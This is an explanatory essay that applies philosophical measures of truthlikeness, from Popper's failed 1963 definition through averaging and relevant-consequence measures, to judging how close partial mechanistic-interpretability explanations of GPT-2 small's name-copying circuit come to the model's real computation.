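# Measuring How Close a Partial Mechanistic Explanation Comes to a Model's Real Computation

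## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be partly right?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which are tuned on examples during training until the network's outputs are good. Developers choose the architecture and the data, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network takes from input to output, and usually nobody knows them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how.

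Almost all of these explanations are incomplete, and many are wrong in places. Anyone who wants to rely on one needs to know how close it is to the truth, not only whether it is true. Philosophers of science call this closeness to the whole truth about a question truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. Karl Popper proposed the first definition in 1963, and it failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates the idea with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "Nine" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "nine billion". True answers can also differ in truthlikeness, since "between seven and nine" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more".

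### The parts of a network

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it feasible for people to analyze its internal computations. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between the input and the logits, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, at every token position. Unlike the model's weights, the activations change from one input to the next.

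Two kinds of component do most of the computation. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives different weights to the earlier tokens (researchers say it "attends" to them) and writes information based on the heavily weighted ones into the current position. MLP layers, made of neurons, process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144.

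Neurons and heads are convenient units because the architecture defines them. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable in the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the property of the text that the pattern represents, and here the word refers to the pattern.

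A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some explanation, produces a given behaviour. To test such an explanation, researchers intervene by changing some activations partway through the computation and observing the effects downstream. The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activity with zero, its average over some set of inputs, or its activity on a different input (resampling). If the behaviour survives, the component probably didn't matter to it, although networks also have backup components that can compensate for the ablated one.

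### Mary, John and three claims

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. A simple procedure would be enough to do this: list the names so far, strike out any that occur twice, and output what is left. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry it out, and found them. A stripped-down version of their account consists of three claims:

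- *d*: some heads detect the repeated name.
- *s*: other heads suppress attention to it.
- *m*: later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

We stipulate that all three claims are true and that they are everything anyone wants to know. Each could have been true or false, so there are eight possibilities, from *d* & *s* & *m* (the actual one) to the case where all three are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a space of this form to compare theories of truthlikeness, with "hot", "rainy" and "windy" as the three claims. Its basic judgement applies here too, so someone who gets only *d* wrong is closer to the truth than someone who gets all three wrong.

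*d* & *s* & *m* simplifies the published circuit considerably, but we stipulate that it is true so that we have something definite to measure distance from. The published circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect the repetition indirectly, through the token that follows the name's first appearance. Two push against the right answer; Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the damage when the model is about to make a confident mistake. When the researchers ablated all the main name-copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to their surprise, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers also left the MLP layers largely unexamined, though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

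### Four ways to fall short

Suppose a researcher asserts *d* and *m* but never mentions *s*. Her explanation is true but incomplete, because it leaves out why the copying heads pick Mary over John.

Omissions of this kind are hard to notice when the behaviour looks right. The circuit of Wang and colleagues keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it is replaced by averages. But GPT-2 small occasionally gets these sentences wrong, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. Under the same kind of ablation, it matches the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Since the test allows only two answers, the circuit gives the correct name in the other 85% or so of the model's errors. Adding 63 missing pieces to the circuit, each one head at one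 token position, raised the match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered the match on the prompts the model gets right by less than half a percentage point. Some improvement was expected because a search had picked those pieces for this purpose, but random additions of the same size did worse. This is decent evidence that much of the mismatch came from missing parts.

Saying something false is a different fault. Suppose someone asserts *d* and *m* and adds that the middle heads *increase* attention to the repeated name. This account has as much content as the true one, in that it rules out just as many possibilities. More detail won't correct it, because the false claim has to be withdrawn.

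Both faults can come from the tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that its own tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what the method shows may be an artifact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain how these artifacts arise in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trace a replacement model, a more readable model trained to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a chain of steps they find may have no counterpart in the original. They check for this by intervening on the original model, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

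The philosopher John Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, reserves "approximation" for an inexact description of a target system and "idealization" for a second system whose properties give an inexact description of the target. The three claims are an approximation when offered as a description of the real GPT-2 small. A replacement model is an idealization, so a researcher can describe it perfectly and still be wrong about the network it stands in for.

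An explanation can also be at the wrong level of detail. "GPT-2 small outputs the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" is true of nearly all of these sentences, but it doesn't help someone decide which head to edit. A printout of every activation is also true, but it would help almost no one. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm; *d*, *s* and *m* belong with the algorithm. Williams and colleagues argue that no level is privileged and that the right one depends on the researcher's purpose. If so, a level can be wrong only for a particular purpose, whereas a false claim is false regardless of purpose.

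But a change of level sometimes exposes a falsehood. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces what feeds one of the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. When the right name comes second in the opening pair ("John and Mary"), earlier heads tag it as the second item of a pair, and the copying head uses that tag to find it. When the right name comes first, as in the running example, that tag doesn't help, and the head relies on looser cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so the wording is only suggestive. These findings don't make *m* false, but an explanation of *how* the head finds the name will be wrong about many sentences if it gives the same account for all of them.

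The last shortcoming is that an explanation may hold only on some inputs. If we insert "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the example, both names occur twice, so the procedure strikes out both and has nothing left to copy. Wang and colleagues found that the full model preferred the wrong name on 23% of such prompts, compared with less than 1% normally. The repetition does confuse the model, as we would expect from *d* and *s*, but the model is still right far more often than the procedure predicts.

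Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar prompts as well as the model. These are the average logit differences they found:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

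In the middle row, the model still favours Mary with a probability of about 89%. The right-hand column shows that the circuit does better than the whole network, even though the procedure it supposedly carries out cannot work here. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. To isolate the circuit, the experimenter cuts the repetition-detecting heads off from every token except the second "John", so the repetition of "Mary" never reaches them. The circuit therefore gets the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply in the full model.

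The four shortcomings are connected. When the same researchers searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the old heads again, plus extra connections from the additional tokens. The apparent failure of scope was therefore at least partly an omission. A researcher can also always correct a claim that fails on some inputs by adding a restriction such as "on sentences where only one name repeats", but the claim then covers less.

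### Closeness, probability and vagueness

A researcher's confidence in an explanation does not measure how close the explanation is to the truth, and often one rises as the other falls.

Suppose the researcher gives each of *d*, *s* and *m* a 90% chance of being true, independently. Then *d* alone has probability 0.9, and all three together have 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.73. The claim "either some heads detect the repeated name or none do" has probability 1. The empty claim is therefore the most probable of the three, and the whole truth is the least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* generalizes this: the strongest truth about a matter is the least probable of the truths on the evidence, yet it is the closest to the whole truth because it is the whole truth. A claim can even have probability zero and still be close to the truth.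 The encyclopedia's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the example "there are seven planets", which everyone knows to be false but which is closer to the truth than some things everyone knows to be true. A researcher who hedges an explanation until nothing in it could be wrong therefore makes it more probable, but may also make it less truthlike.

Vagueness is also different from distance from the truth. If Alan is 179 cm tall, "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is plainly false but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague and more or less true, but further from the whole truth about his height. Writing on interpretability often includes claims like "these heads are largely responsible for choosing the name". Such a claim is harder to refute than *d* & *s* & *m*, mostly because it specifies so little.

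### The whole truth about what?

In most sciences, the truth is hard to find because researchers have limited access to what they study, but they have full access to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have every weight, the full architecture, exact observations, perfectly repeatable experiments, and the power to alter any part at any moment. They compare this to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Yet researchers still don't understand the networks. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to *use* knowledge of the mechanisms to predict what the network will do on new inputs or to achieve some other practical goal. Nobody can do that by reading a list of more than a hundred million weights, and running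 the network on a new input gives the output without using any knowledge of the mechanisms.

"The whole truth about GPT-2 small" is a poor target. If it means everything that is true of the network, the weights and architecture already determine it, and any account short enough for a person to follow is far from complete. Philosophers faced the same problem with the whole truth about the world, and they usually respond by making the target relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents "the Truth" as the set of true sentences in some chosen language. The language for the toy weather has three basic terms, and the language for the running example has *d*, *s* and *m*.

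Judging how close an explanation comes to a network's computation requires first choosing a question and a vocabulary. The question specifies which behaviour to explain, and on which inputs. The circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors hardly matters to someone who asks how the model gets these sentences right, since the model gets so few wrong, but it makes the circuit nearly useless to someone who asks why the model fails. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds the choice of question into its definition of faithfulness, the field's term for how well an explanation matches the network's own computation. Under this definition, the interpreter picks the measure of error and the inputs it applies to. The vocabulary is the set of units the explanation uses, such as heads or features, and changing it can change which of two explanations is closer.

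Researchers disagree about whether a single truth remains once both are fixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, written in terms of the structures it has learned, and that human explanations are good to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition, but their objection is mostly about levels and purposes, and a truthlikeness theorist can accommodate it by specifying the level along with the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a harder problem, which is that many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers require both faithfulness and minimality. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry could choose between them. An explanation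 close to one would not automatically be close to the other. The stipulation in the running example avoids this problem, but for a real network, somebody has to argue that there is one target or say how to measure distance to several.

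## Why did the first definition of closeness to truth fail?

### Why Popper needed a definition

Popper held that science aims at the truth, that its theories are probably false, and that it makes progress anyway. If all its theories are false, science can't progress by replacing false theories with true ones, so some false theories must be closer to the truth than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers worried about this problem before the middle of the twentieth century, because most still hoped for infallible knowledge and thought that giving up on it meant accepting scepticism. Popper had already given up that hope in his early work, but there he took the bleak view that a science could progress only by refuting its own theories.

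Popper liked to illustrate closeness to truth with astronomy. The theory that the stars circle a motionless earth is further from the truth than Copernicus's theory that the planets move in circles around the sun. Kepler's theory of elliptical orbits is closer, and Newton's is closer still. Hardly anyone disputes this ranking, although all four theories are false. Popper wanted a definition that would explain this ranking.

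### The 1963 definition

Popper's definition, from *Conjectures and Refutations*, compares the consequences of theories. A consequence of a theory is any statement that must be true if the theory is true. For example, the consequences of the explanation "*d* & *m*" include *d*, *m*, and "*d* or *s*". All the consequences of a true theory are true, but a false theory has both true and false consequences. Popper called the set of a theory's true consequences its truth content and the set of its false consequences its falsity content.

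Theory B is then closer to the truth than theory A if B has all of A's true consequences, A has all of B's false consequences, and the two theories differ in at least one of these respects. In symbols:

True(A) ⊆ True(B) and False(B) ⊆ False(A), with at least one of the inclusions strict.

This definition is attractive partly because it ranks the whole truth as closer than anything else. Among true theories, those with more content are closer, so "*d* & *m*" is closer than *d* alone even though it is less probable. The definition also seemed to fit how scientists choose between theories that have already failed. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* (2024) explains that if every experiment that refutes B also refutes A, but B makes some correct predictions that A doesn't, Popper could take this as evidence that B is closer to the truth, even though both are false.

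### The Tichý–Miller theorem

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* (Smith, 1984) also credits John Harris. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two paragraphs.

Suppose A and B are both false, and B is closer to the truth. Then either B has a true consequence that A lacks, or A has a false consequence that B lacks.

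Suppose B entails a truth, *t*, that A doesn't. Since B is false, it also has some false consequence, *f*. B therefore entails "*t* and *f*", which is false because *f* is. A doesn't entail "*t* and *f*", because it doesn't entail *t*. So B has a false consequence that A lacks, and is not closer to the truth by the definition.

Now suppose A entails a falsehood, *g*, that B does not. Again let *f* be any false consequence of B, and consider the statement "if *f* then *g*". It is true, because in standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. A entails it, because A entails *g*, and *g* entails it. B doesn't entail it, because B entails *f*, so if B also entailed "if *f* then *g*", it would entail *g*. So A has a true consequence that B lacks, and again B is not closer to the truth.

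The running example shows how strange this is. Suppose explanation A gets everything wrong (not-*d* & not-*s* & not-*m*), while explanation B is wrong only about the detection of the repeated name (not-*d* & *s* & *m*). B is obviously better. But because B adds the truth *s* while keeping the falsehood not-*d*, it also adds the falsehood "*s* and not-*d*". And because B gives up the falsehood not-*s*, it loses the truth "if not-*d* then not-*s*". In words, this truth is "if no heads detect the repeated name, then no heads suppress attention to it". It counts in A's favor, but it is true only because some heads do detect the name.

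Three claims give only eight possibilities, so we can count an explanation's consequences. A statement is defined by which possibilities it allows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different statements. An explanation entails a statement if the statement allows every possibility that the explanation allows.

| Explanation | True consequences | False consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *d* & *s* & *m* (the whole truth) | 128 | 0 |
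| *d* | 16 | 0 |
| "*d* or not-*d*" (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| not-*d* | 8 | 8 |
| not-*d* & *s* | 32 | 32 |
| not-*d* & *s* & *m* | 64 | 64 |
| not-*d* & not-*s* & not-*m* | 64 | 64 |

Every false explanation has as many true consequences as false ones, because each false consequence can be paired with a true one by adding "or else *d* & *s* & *m*". For example, adding the true claim *s* to not-*d* quadruples both counts. If we scored explanations by subtracting the number of false consequences from the number of true ones, every false explanation would score zero, below the empty statement's score of one. Popper's original definition has a similar defect. A false theory always has some false consequences and an empty truth has none, so under his definition Newton's theory of motion can't be closer to the truth than "either it is raining or it isn't".

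The theorem also undermines the argument from experiments. If A and B are both false, B can do better than A on every test carried out so far, but it can't do better across all their consequences. So a good experimental record can't be evidence that B is closer to the truth in Popper's sense, because the theorem already rules that out.

In a 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), Popper recalled accepting the criticism "within minutes of its presentation" and wondering why he hadn't seen the mistake himself. But he denied that it damaged his theory of science. He thought that examples like the one from astronomy show that people can talk sensibly about closeness to the truth without a formal definition, and he proposed to keep using the concept without one.

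This reply is reasonable when everyone agrees on the ranking, but it helps less when two researchers disagree about which of their partial explanations of a network is better, because they have no shared intuition to rely on.

Restating the theories in other terms would not help either. Miller pointed out, in a reply to a reader of Critical Rationalism's *Popper on verisimilitude* (2013), that the 1963 definition does not depend on language, so this failure is separate from his argument about translation.

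### Counting only the truths

One possible repair is to drop falsity content and compare only truth content. B is then closer to the truth than A if it has all of A's true consequences and more. Popper was drawn to this idea, and it lets some false theories be closer to the truth than others. For example, "not-*d* & *s*" has all eight of the true consequences of not-*d* and 24 more, so it correctly counts as closer.

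But "not-*d* & not-*s*" also has 32 true consequences, including the same eight. By this definition, a researcher who is wrong about *d* would get closer to the truth by also being wrong about *s*, and closer still by being wrong about *m*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because anyone could improve a false theory by adding any claim to it.

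The problem extends beyond silly examples. Miller (1977), in *On distance from the truth as a true distance*, notes that the true consequences of a theory A are together equivalent to a single statement, "A or the whole truth". Suppose A is false and another false theory, B, entails that statement. Then every possibility B allows is either one that A allows or the actual one. Since B is false, it rules out the actual one, so all of B's possibilities are among A's. This means B is either A itself or A with something added. One false theory therefore has more truth content than another exactly when it is logically stronger.

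That comparison doesn't depend on what the truth is. Someone who knew that two explanations of GPT-2 small were both false, and that one was stronger, could rank them without running the model, so the comparison can't measure how well an explanation fits the network.

Self-contradictory explanations score even better, because a contradiction entails every statement, including every truth, and so ties with the whole truth on this measure. Cevolani (2011) similarly notes in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information* that if only content mattered, a plain contradiction would be closer to the truth than any other theory.

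The opposite rule, that false theories get closer to the truth as they get weaker, doesn't work either. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who retreats from "the moon is made of green cheese" to "the moon is made of green cheese or Dutch gouda", which is a weaker claim but no closer to the truth.

In the running example, we can strengthen not-*d* by adding *s* and *m*, which improves it, or by adding not-*s* and not-*m*, which makes it worse. Both results are false and rule out the same number of possibilities, so any formula that depends only on whether an explanation is true and how much it rules out gives them the same score. A formula that separates them must also depend on what the explanation gets right.

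### Which predictions should count?

A common explanation is that Popper counted too many consequences. Once we have credited B for *s* and penalized it for not-*d*, the statement "*s* and not-*d*" adds no information about the network, but his definition counts it as another error.

Suppose we count only the basic claims, meaning *d*, *s*, *m* and their negations. B then has two true consequences and one false one, while A's three are all false. Since B's one error is also among A's, B is closer to the truth by Popper's rule. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) shows that this restriction avoids the collapse but is too crude, because "*d* or *s*" entails no basic claim and so gets no credit. Later measures try to do better, but they all need some decision about what matters, which logic alone doesn't supply.

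Researchers face the same decision when they score a mechanistic explanation by its predictions. Suppose two explanations each predict the results of ten ablation experiments. Explanation X is wrong only about experiment 1, and explanation Y is wrong about experiments 2 and 3, so X leads nine to eight. The tester then adds nine items to the scoresheet. Each gives a point for being right about both experiment 1 and a different one of the other nine experiments. X gets none of these points and Y gets seven, so Y now leads fifteen to nine. The lead changed without any new experiment because X's one mistake now counts ten times.

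The mix of prompts in an ordinary test can unintentionally have an effect similar to that scoresheet's. The Mary-and-John circuit matches GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong. If the model's errors make up 0.7% of the test, as they did in the original study, the circuit matches the model about 98.9% of the time. If they make up half the test, the same circuit matches the model about 57% of the time.

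Both numbers are correct, and which one is more useful depends on the question. But each depends on the mix of prompts the researcher chose, so reporting either one is incomplete without describing that mix.

The Tichý–Miller theorem doesn't rule out scoring explanations on a fixed list of experiments. It applies when we count all the consequences of a theory, and a fixed list leaves most of them out. One false explanation can pass every test on the list that another passes, and some that the other fails. The ranking then depends on which experiments are on the list, so we need to justify that choice separately.

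The penalty for wrong predictions needs the same care. If a score counts correct predictions and ignores incorrect ones, a researcher can raise it by adding guesses to an explanation, because wrong guesses don't lower the score.

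## Which later measures rank false but useful explanations, and where do they go wrong?

Suppose a researcher is right about *d* and *s* but thinks that no heads copy the remaining name to the output. Her explanation, *d* & *s* & not-*m*, is false, but a colleague who wants to edit the heads that detect the repeated name could still use it. A good measure should rank it above an explanation that is wrong about all three claims, and also above "*d* or not-*d*", which is true but useless.

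Since 1974 philosophers have developed three families of measures that try to rank false but useful explanations. Content measures compare the possibilities that explanations rule out. Likeness measures start from the similarity between the actual possibility and each one an explanation allows. Relevant-consequence measures count true and false consequences, as Popper did, but leave out the ones that made his definition fail.

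### Comparing what explanations rule out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the content measures of David Miller and Theo Kuipers, who treated a theory as the set of possibilities it allows and measured how much that set differs from the one the truth allows. The whole truth allows only the actual possibility, so an explanation's distance from the truth is the number of other possibilities it allows, plus one if it rules out the actual possibility.

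On this count, *d* & *s* has a distance of 1, *d* has 3, and the empty statement has 7. The false explanation *d* & *s* & not-*m* has 2, because it allows one wrong possibility and rules out the right one. It therefore ranks closer to the truth than the empty statement, which no falsehood could do under Popper's definition. But the explanation that is wrong about all three claims also has 2, and not-*d* has 5. A researcher who starts with not-*d* could reduce the distance from 5 to 2 by adding two more false claims, so the child's play objection applies here too.

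Miller accepts results like this because the measures that avoid them depend on the vocabulary in which a theory is written. But such results are a serious drawback for anyone who wants to rank explanations of a network.

### Counting the errors in each possibility

In the mid-1970s Pavel Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently suggested starting from the possibilities. In the running example, we can count how many of *d*, *s* and *m* each of the eight possibilities has wrong. One possibility has no errors, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

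That is enough to score an explanation that settles every claim, since it allows only one possibility. For example, *d* & *s* & not-*m* is one error from the truth. But *d* alone leaves *s* and *m* open, so it allows four possibilities, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. To score *d*, we need a rule for combining those four numbers.

Hilpinen used only two of the possibilities an explanation allows, the one with the fewest errors and the one with the most. The first error count indicates how close the explanation is to being true, and the second indicates how little it tells us. On his definition, one explanation is closer to the truth than another if neither of its error counts is higher and at least one is lower.

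Hilpinen's definition ranks some false explanations above others, but it never ranks a false explanation above a true one. A true explanation has no errors in its best case because it allows the actual possibility, while a false explanation has at least one. For example, *d* & *s* & not-*m* has one error in its worst case and the empty statement has three, but the empty statement has the better best case, so the definition leaves the two unranked.

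A numerical score avoids the problem, because a good worst case can then make up for an imperfect best case. Philosophers have proposed three main formulas:

- The min–max average, which Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested in 1977, is halfway between the fewest errors and the most.
- The average, which Tichý and Graham Oddie favour, is the total number of errors divided by the number of possibilities allowed.
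- The min–sum average, Niiniluoto's later proposal, is halfway between the fewest errors and the total.

A lower score means closer to the truth:

| Explanation | True? | Errors in each possibility allowed | Min–max average | Average | Min–sum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* & *s* & *m* | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* & *s* | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *d* | yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
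| *d* & *s* & not-*m* | no | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| not-*d* | no | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| not-*d* & not-*s* | no | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| not-*d* & not-*s* & not-*m* | no | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "*d* or not-*d*" (empty) | yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

All three formulas rank *d* & *s* & not-*m* above both the empty statement and the explanation that is wrong about everything, as we wanted.

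The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives averages of 1.3 for a single true claim and 1.7 for a single false one, but these are misprints, since the errors in the table average exactly 1 and 2. The encyclopedia says that averaging ranks the false claim *d* & *s* & not-*m* ahead of the true claim *d*, but the two tie because both average 1. A correct example compares *d* & *s* & not-*m* with "*d* or *s*", which is true but averages 7/6, or about 1.17.

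### Where the min–max average fails

The min–max average and the plain average are the same in every row of the table because each explanation is a (possibly empty) list of claims, so its errors spread evenly around the midpoint. The two measures can differ for explanations that contain an "or".

The statement "at most one of the three claims is wrong, or all of them are" allows possibilities with 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 errors. "All three claims are right, or at most one is" allows possibilities with 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The first statement should score better, since four of its five possibilities have at most one error, while four of the second's have at least two. The min–max average gives both a score of 1.5 because it uses only the smallest and largest number of errors. The plain average gives 1.2 and 1.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* uses a more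 general version of this case against the min–max average, and it seems to me a decisive objection to using only the extremes when all the distances are available.

### Where averaging fails

Averaging sometimes breaks Popper's principle that the stronger of two truths is closer to the whole truth. "*d* or not-*s*" is true and means "if any heads suppress attention to the repeated name, some heads detect it". It allows six possibilities with nine errors, an average of 1.5. The weaker statement "*d* or not-*s* or *m*" allows seven possibilities with ten errors, an average of about 1.43. The stronger truth therefore scores worse than the weaker one and the same as the empty statement.

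This happens because the stronger statement also rules out the possibility that only *d* is wrong. That possibility is nearly right, so removing it raises the average number of errors among those that remain. A true statement can also score worse than the empty one. "It is not the case that *m* is the only false claim" rules out just one possibility, which has one error, and the remaining seven average 11/7, or about 1.57.

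The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the idea that a stronger true claim may be further from the truth than a weaker true one. There are eight planets, so it is false that their number is "between 10 and 20", "between 11 and 20", and so on up to "exactly 20". These claims get stronger and, intuitively, further from the truth. Adding "or 8" to each makes them all true, but it would be odd if this small change made the sequence get closer to the truth instead.

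But averaging only partly follows this pattern. The average distance is 6.4 for "8 or between 10 and 20", rises to 8.4 for "8 or between 17 and 20", then falls below its starting value to 6.0 for "8 or 20". The example therefore weakens the case for Popper's principle but gives little support to averaging in particular.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Niiniluoto objected instead that averaging unfairly favours theories that are true in many possibilities near the truth, when it should favour bold theories that rule out many possibilities. For example, "exactly one of the three claims is wrong" allows three possibilities with one error each, so its average error is 1. The theory *d* & *s* & not-*m* gets the same score, even though it specifies whether each claim is true and is right about two of them.

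### Where the min–sum average fails

Niiniluoto's formula rewards boldness by using the total number of errors, which grows with every wrong possibility an explanation leaves open. Of two true explanations, the stronger always scores better, because both have the same best case and the stronger has a smaller total. "Exactly one of the three claims is wrong" now scores 2, while *d* & *s* & not-*m* scores 1.

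In the table, adding a third error to not-*d* & not-*s* improves its score from 3.5 to 3.0. The best case gets worse, from two errors to three, but the total falls from five to three because the explanation now allows only one possibility. An explanation that starts as not-*d* improves its score with each added error, from 4.5 to 3.5 to 3.0.

This particular paradox comes partly from a simplified formula. Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, gives the version that Niiniluoto actually defends, which first puts both parts on a scale from 0 to 1:

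distance = γ × (fewest errors ÷ 3) + γ′ × (total errors ÷ 12)

The 3 and the 12 are the largest values possible in the running example, and γ and γ′ are weights that someone has to choose. If both are one half, not-*d* & not-*s* scores 13/24 and the explanation with three errors scores 15/24, so the third error now makes the score worse. The paradox returns only if γ′ is more than twice γ.

However, equal weights produce another odd result. "At least one of the three claims is wrong" is false, but it allows every possibility except the actual one. It scores 16/24, which ranks it further from the truth than "all three claims are wrong". The order reverses only if γ is more than 9/8 of γ′. We can choose such weights, but then they come from our judgements about cases, so we can't use the formula as an independent check on those judgements.

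Kuipers similarly objects that the formula adds two different kinds of quantity, a distance (the fewest errors) and a ratio of summed distances. He prefers to multiply. In the simplest of his three measures, an explanation's closeness to the truth is one minus its smallest distance, all divided by the number of possibilities it allows. This measure has no weights, and an explanation that settles every claim gets exactly the closeness of its one possibility.

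But this measure rewards guessing. The true explanation *d* & *s* allows two possibilities, so its closeness is 1/2. If the researcher adds the false claim not-*m*, only one possibility remains, one error away from the truth, and her closeness rises to 2/3. Kuipers's other two measures also prefer the false explanation here. A false statement is supposed to improve when we add the truth as an alternative, but he acknowledges that his measures meet this requirement only under certain conditions. For an explanation of a network, rewarding guesses seems a worse fault than the one he set out to fix, because it penalizes a researcher for leaving out something she doesn't know.

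### Counting only the relevant consequences

Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner thought Popper had the right idea but counted too many consequences. They break an explanation into its smallest relevant consequences, each a basic claim, the negation of one, or several of these joined by "or".

They also exclude consequences padded with an arbitrary alternative. Not-*s* entails "not-*s* or *d*", but it would still do so if any other statement replaced *d*, so *d* contributes nothing and the consequence is irrelevant. Together, the two restrictions remove both kinds of statement that the Tichý–Miller proof relies on, such as "*s* and not-*d*" and "if not-*d* then not-*s*".

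With these restrictions, Popper's comparison ranks false explanations sensibly. For example, it places *d* & not-*s* closer to the truth than not-*s*, and not-*s* closer than not-*d* & not-*s*. But in this form it still ranks no falsehood above any truth. Schurz and Weingartner later gave each relevant consequence a numerical weight and summed the weights, so some falsehoods can score higher than some truths. Their scheme also keeps Popper's principle in the case where averaging violates it. "*d* or not-*s*" gets 1/6, which is better than the 1/9 for the weaker "*d* or not-*s* or *m*".

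The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adding up weights requires a finite list of consequences, and that scientific theories need a richer logic than the one used for *d*, *s* and *m*. Ken Gemes has tried to extend the approach to a richer logic, dividing theories into parts slightly more coarsely.

Gustavo Cevolani and Roberto Festa took another route in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*. Instead of counting only the basic claims that an explanation entails, they give partial credit. "*d* or *s*" allows six possibilities, and *d* is true in four of them, compared with half of all eight possibilities. The statement therefore provides some information about *d*. The formula for the credit is:

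credit for a true claim = 2 × (share of allowed possibilities in which it is true − 1/2)

Each claim's score is 1 if the explanation entails it, 0 if the explanation is neutral about it, and −1 if the explanation entails its opposite. The explanation "*d* or *s*" scores 1/3 on both *d* and *s* and 0 on *m*, for an average of 2/9, or about 0.22. The explanation *d* & *s* & not-*m* scores 1, 1 and −1, for an average of 1/3, so the false but useful explanation again ranks above the weak but true one.

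Cevolani and Festa then prove that their measure always gives the same ranking as the Tichý–Oddie average. This is because we get the same average number of errors whether we count the errors in each possibility and average the counts, or find the share of possibilities in which each claim is wrong and add up the shares.

People with such different starting points arrived at the same ranking, which is some evidence for averaging. But the new measure also has the old paradox, since it gives "*d* or not-*s*" a score of 0 and the weaker "*d* or not-*s* or *m*" about 0.05. Cevolani and Festa show that this can't happen when the explanations are plain lists of claims, because adding a true claim to a true list always raises its score.

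The measures treat hedging differently. Suppose a researcher weakens not-*d* to "not-*d* or not-*m*", which is also false. Averaging counts this as a small improvement, from 2.0 errors to 1.83, because the researcher now asserts less that is wrong. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* reports that Niiniluoto's measure does not count it as an improvement, because the best case still has one error and the weaker statement tells us less. Both measures count errors the same way but penalize vagueness differently, so similarity alone can't settle which is right.

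### From possibilities to whole explanations

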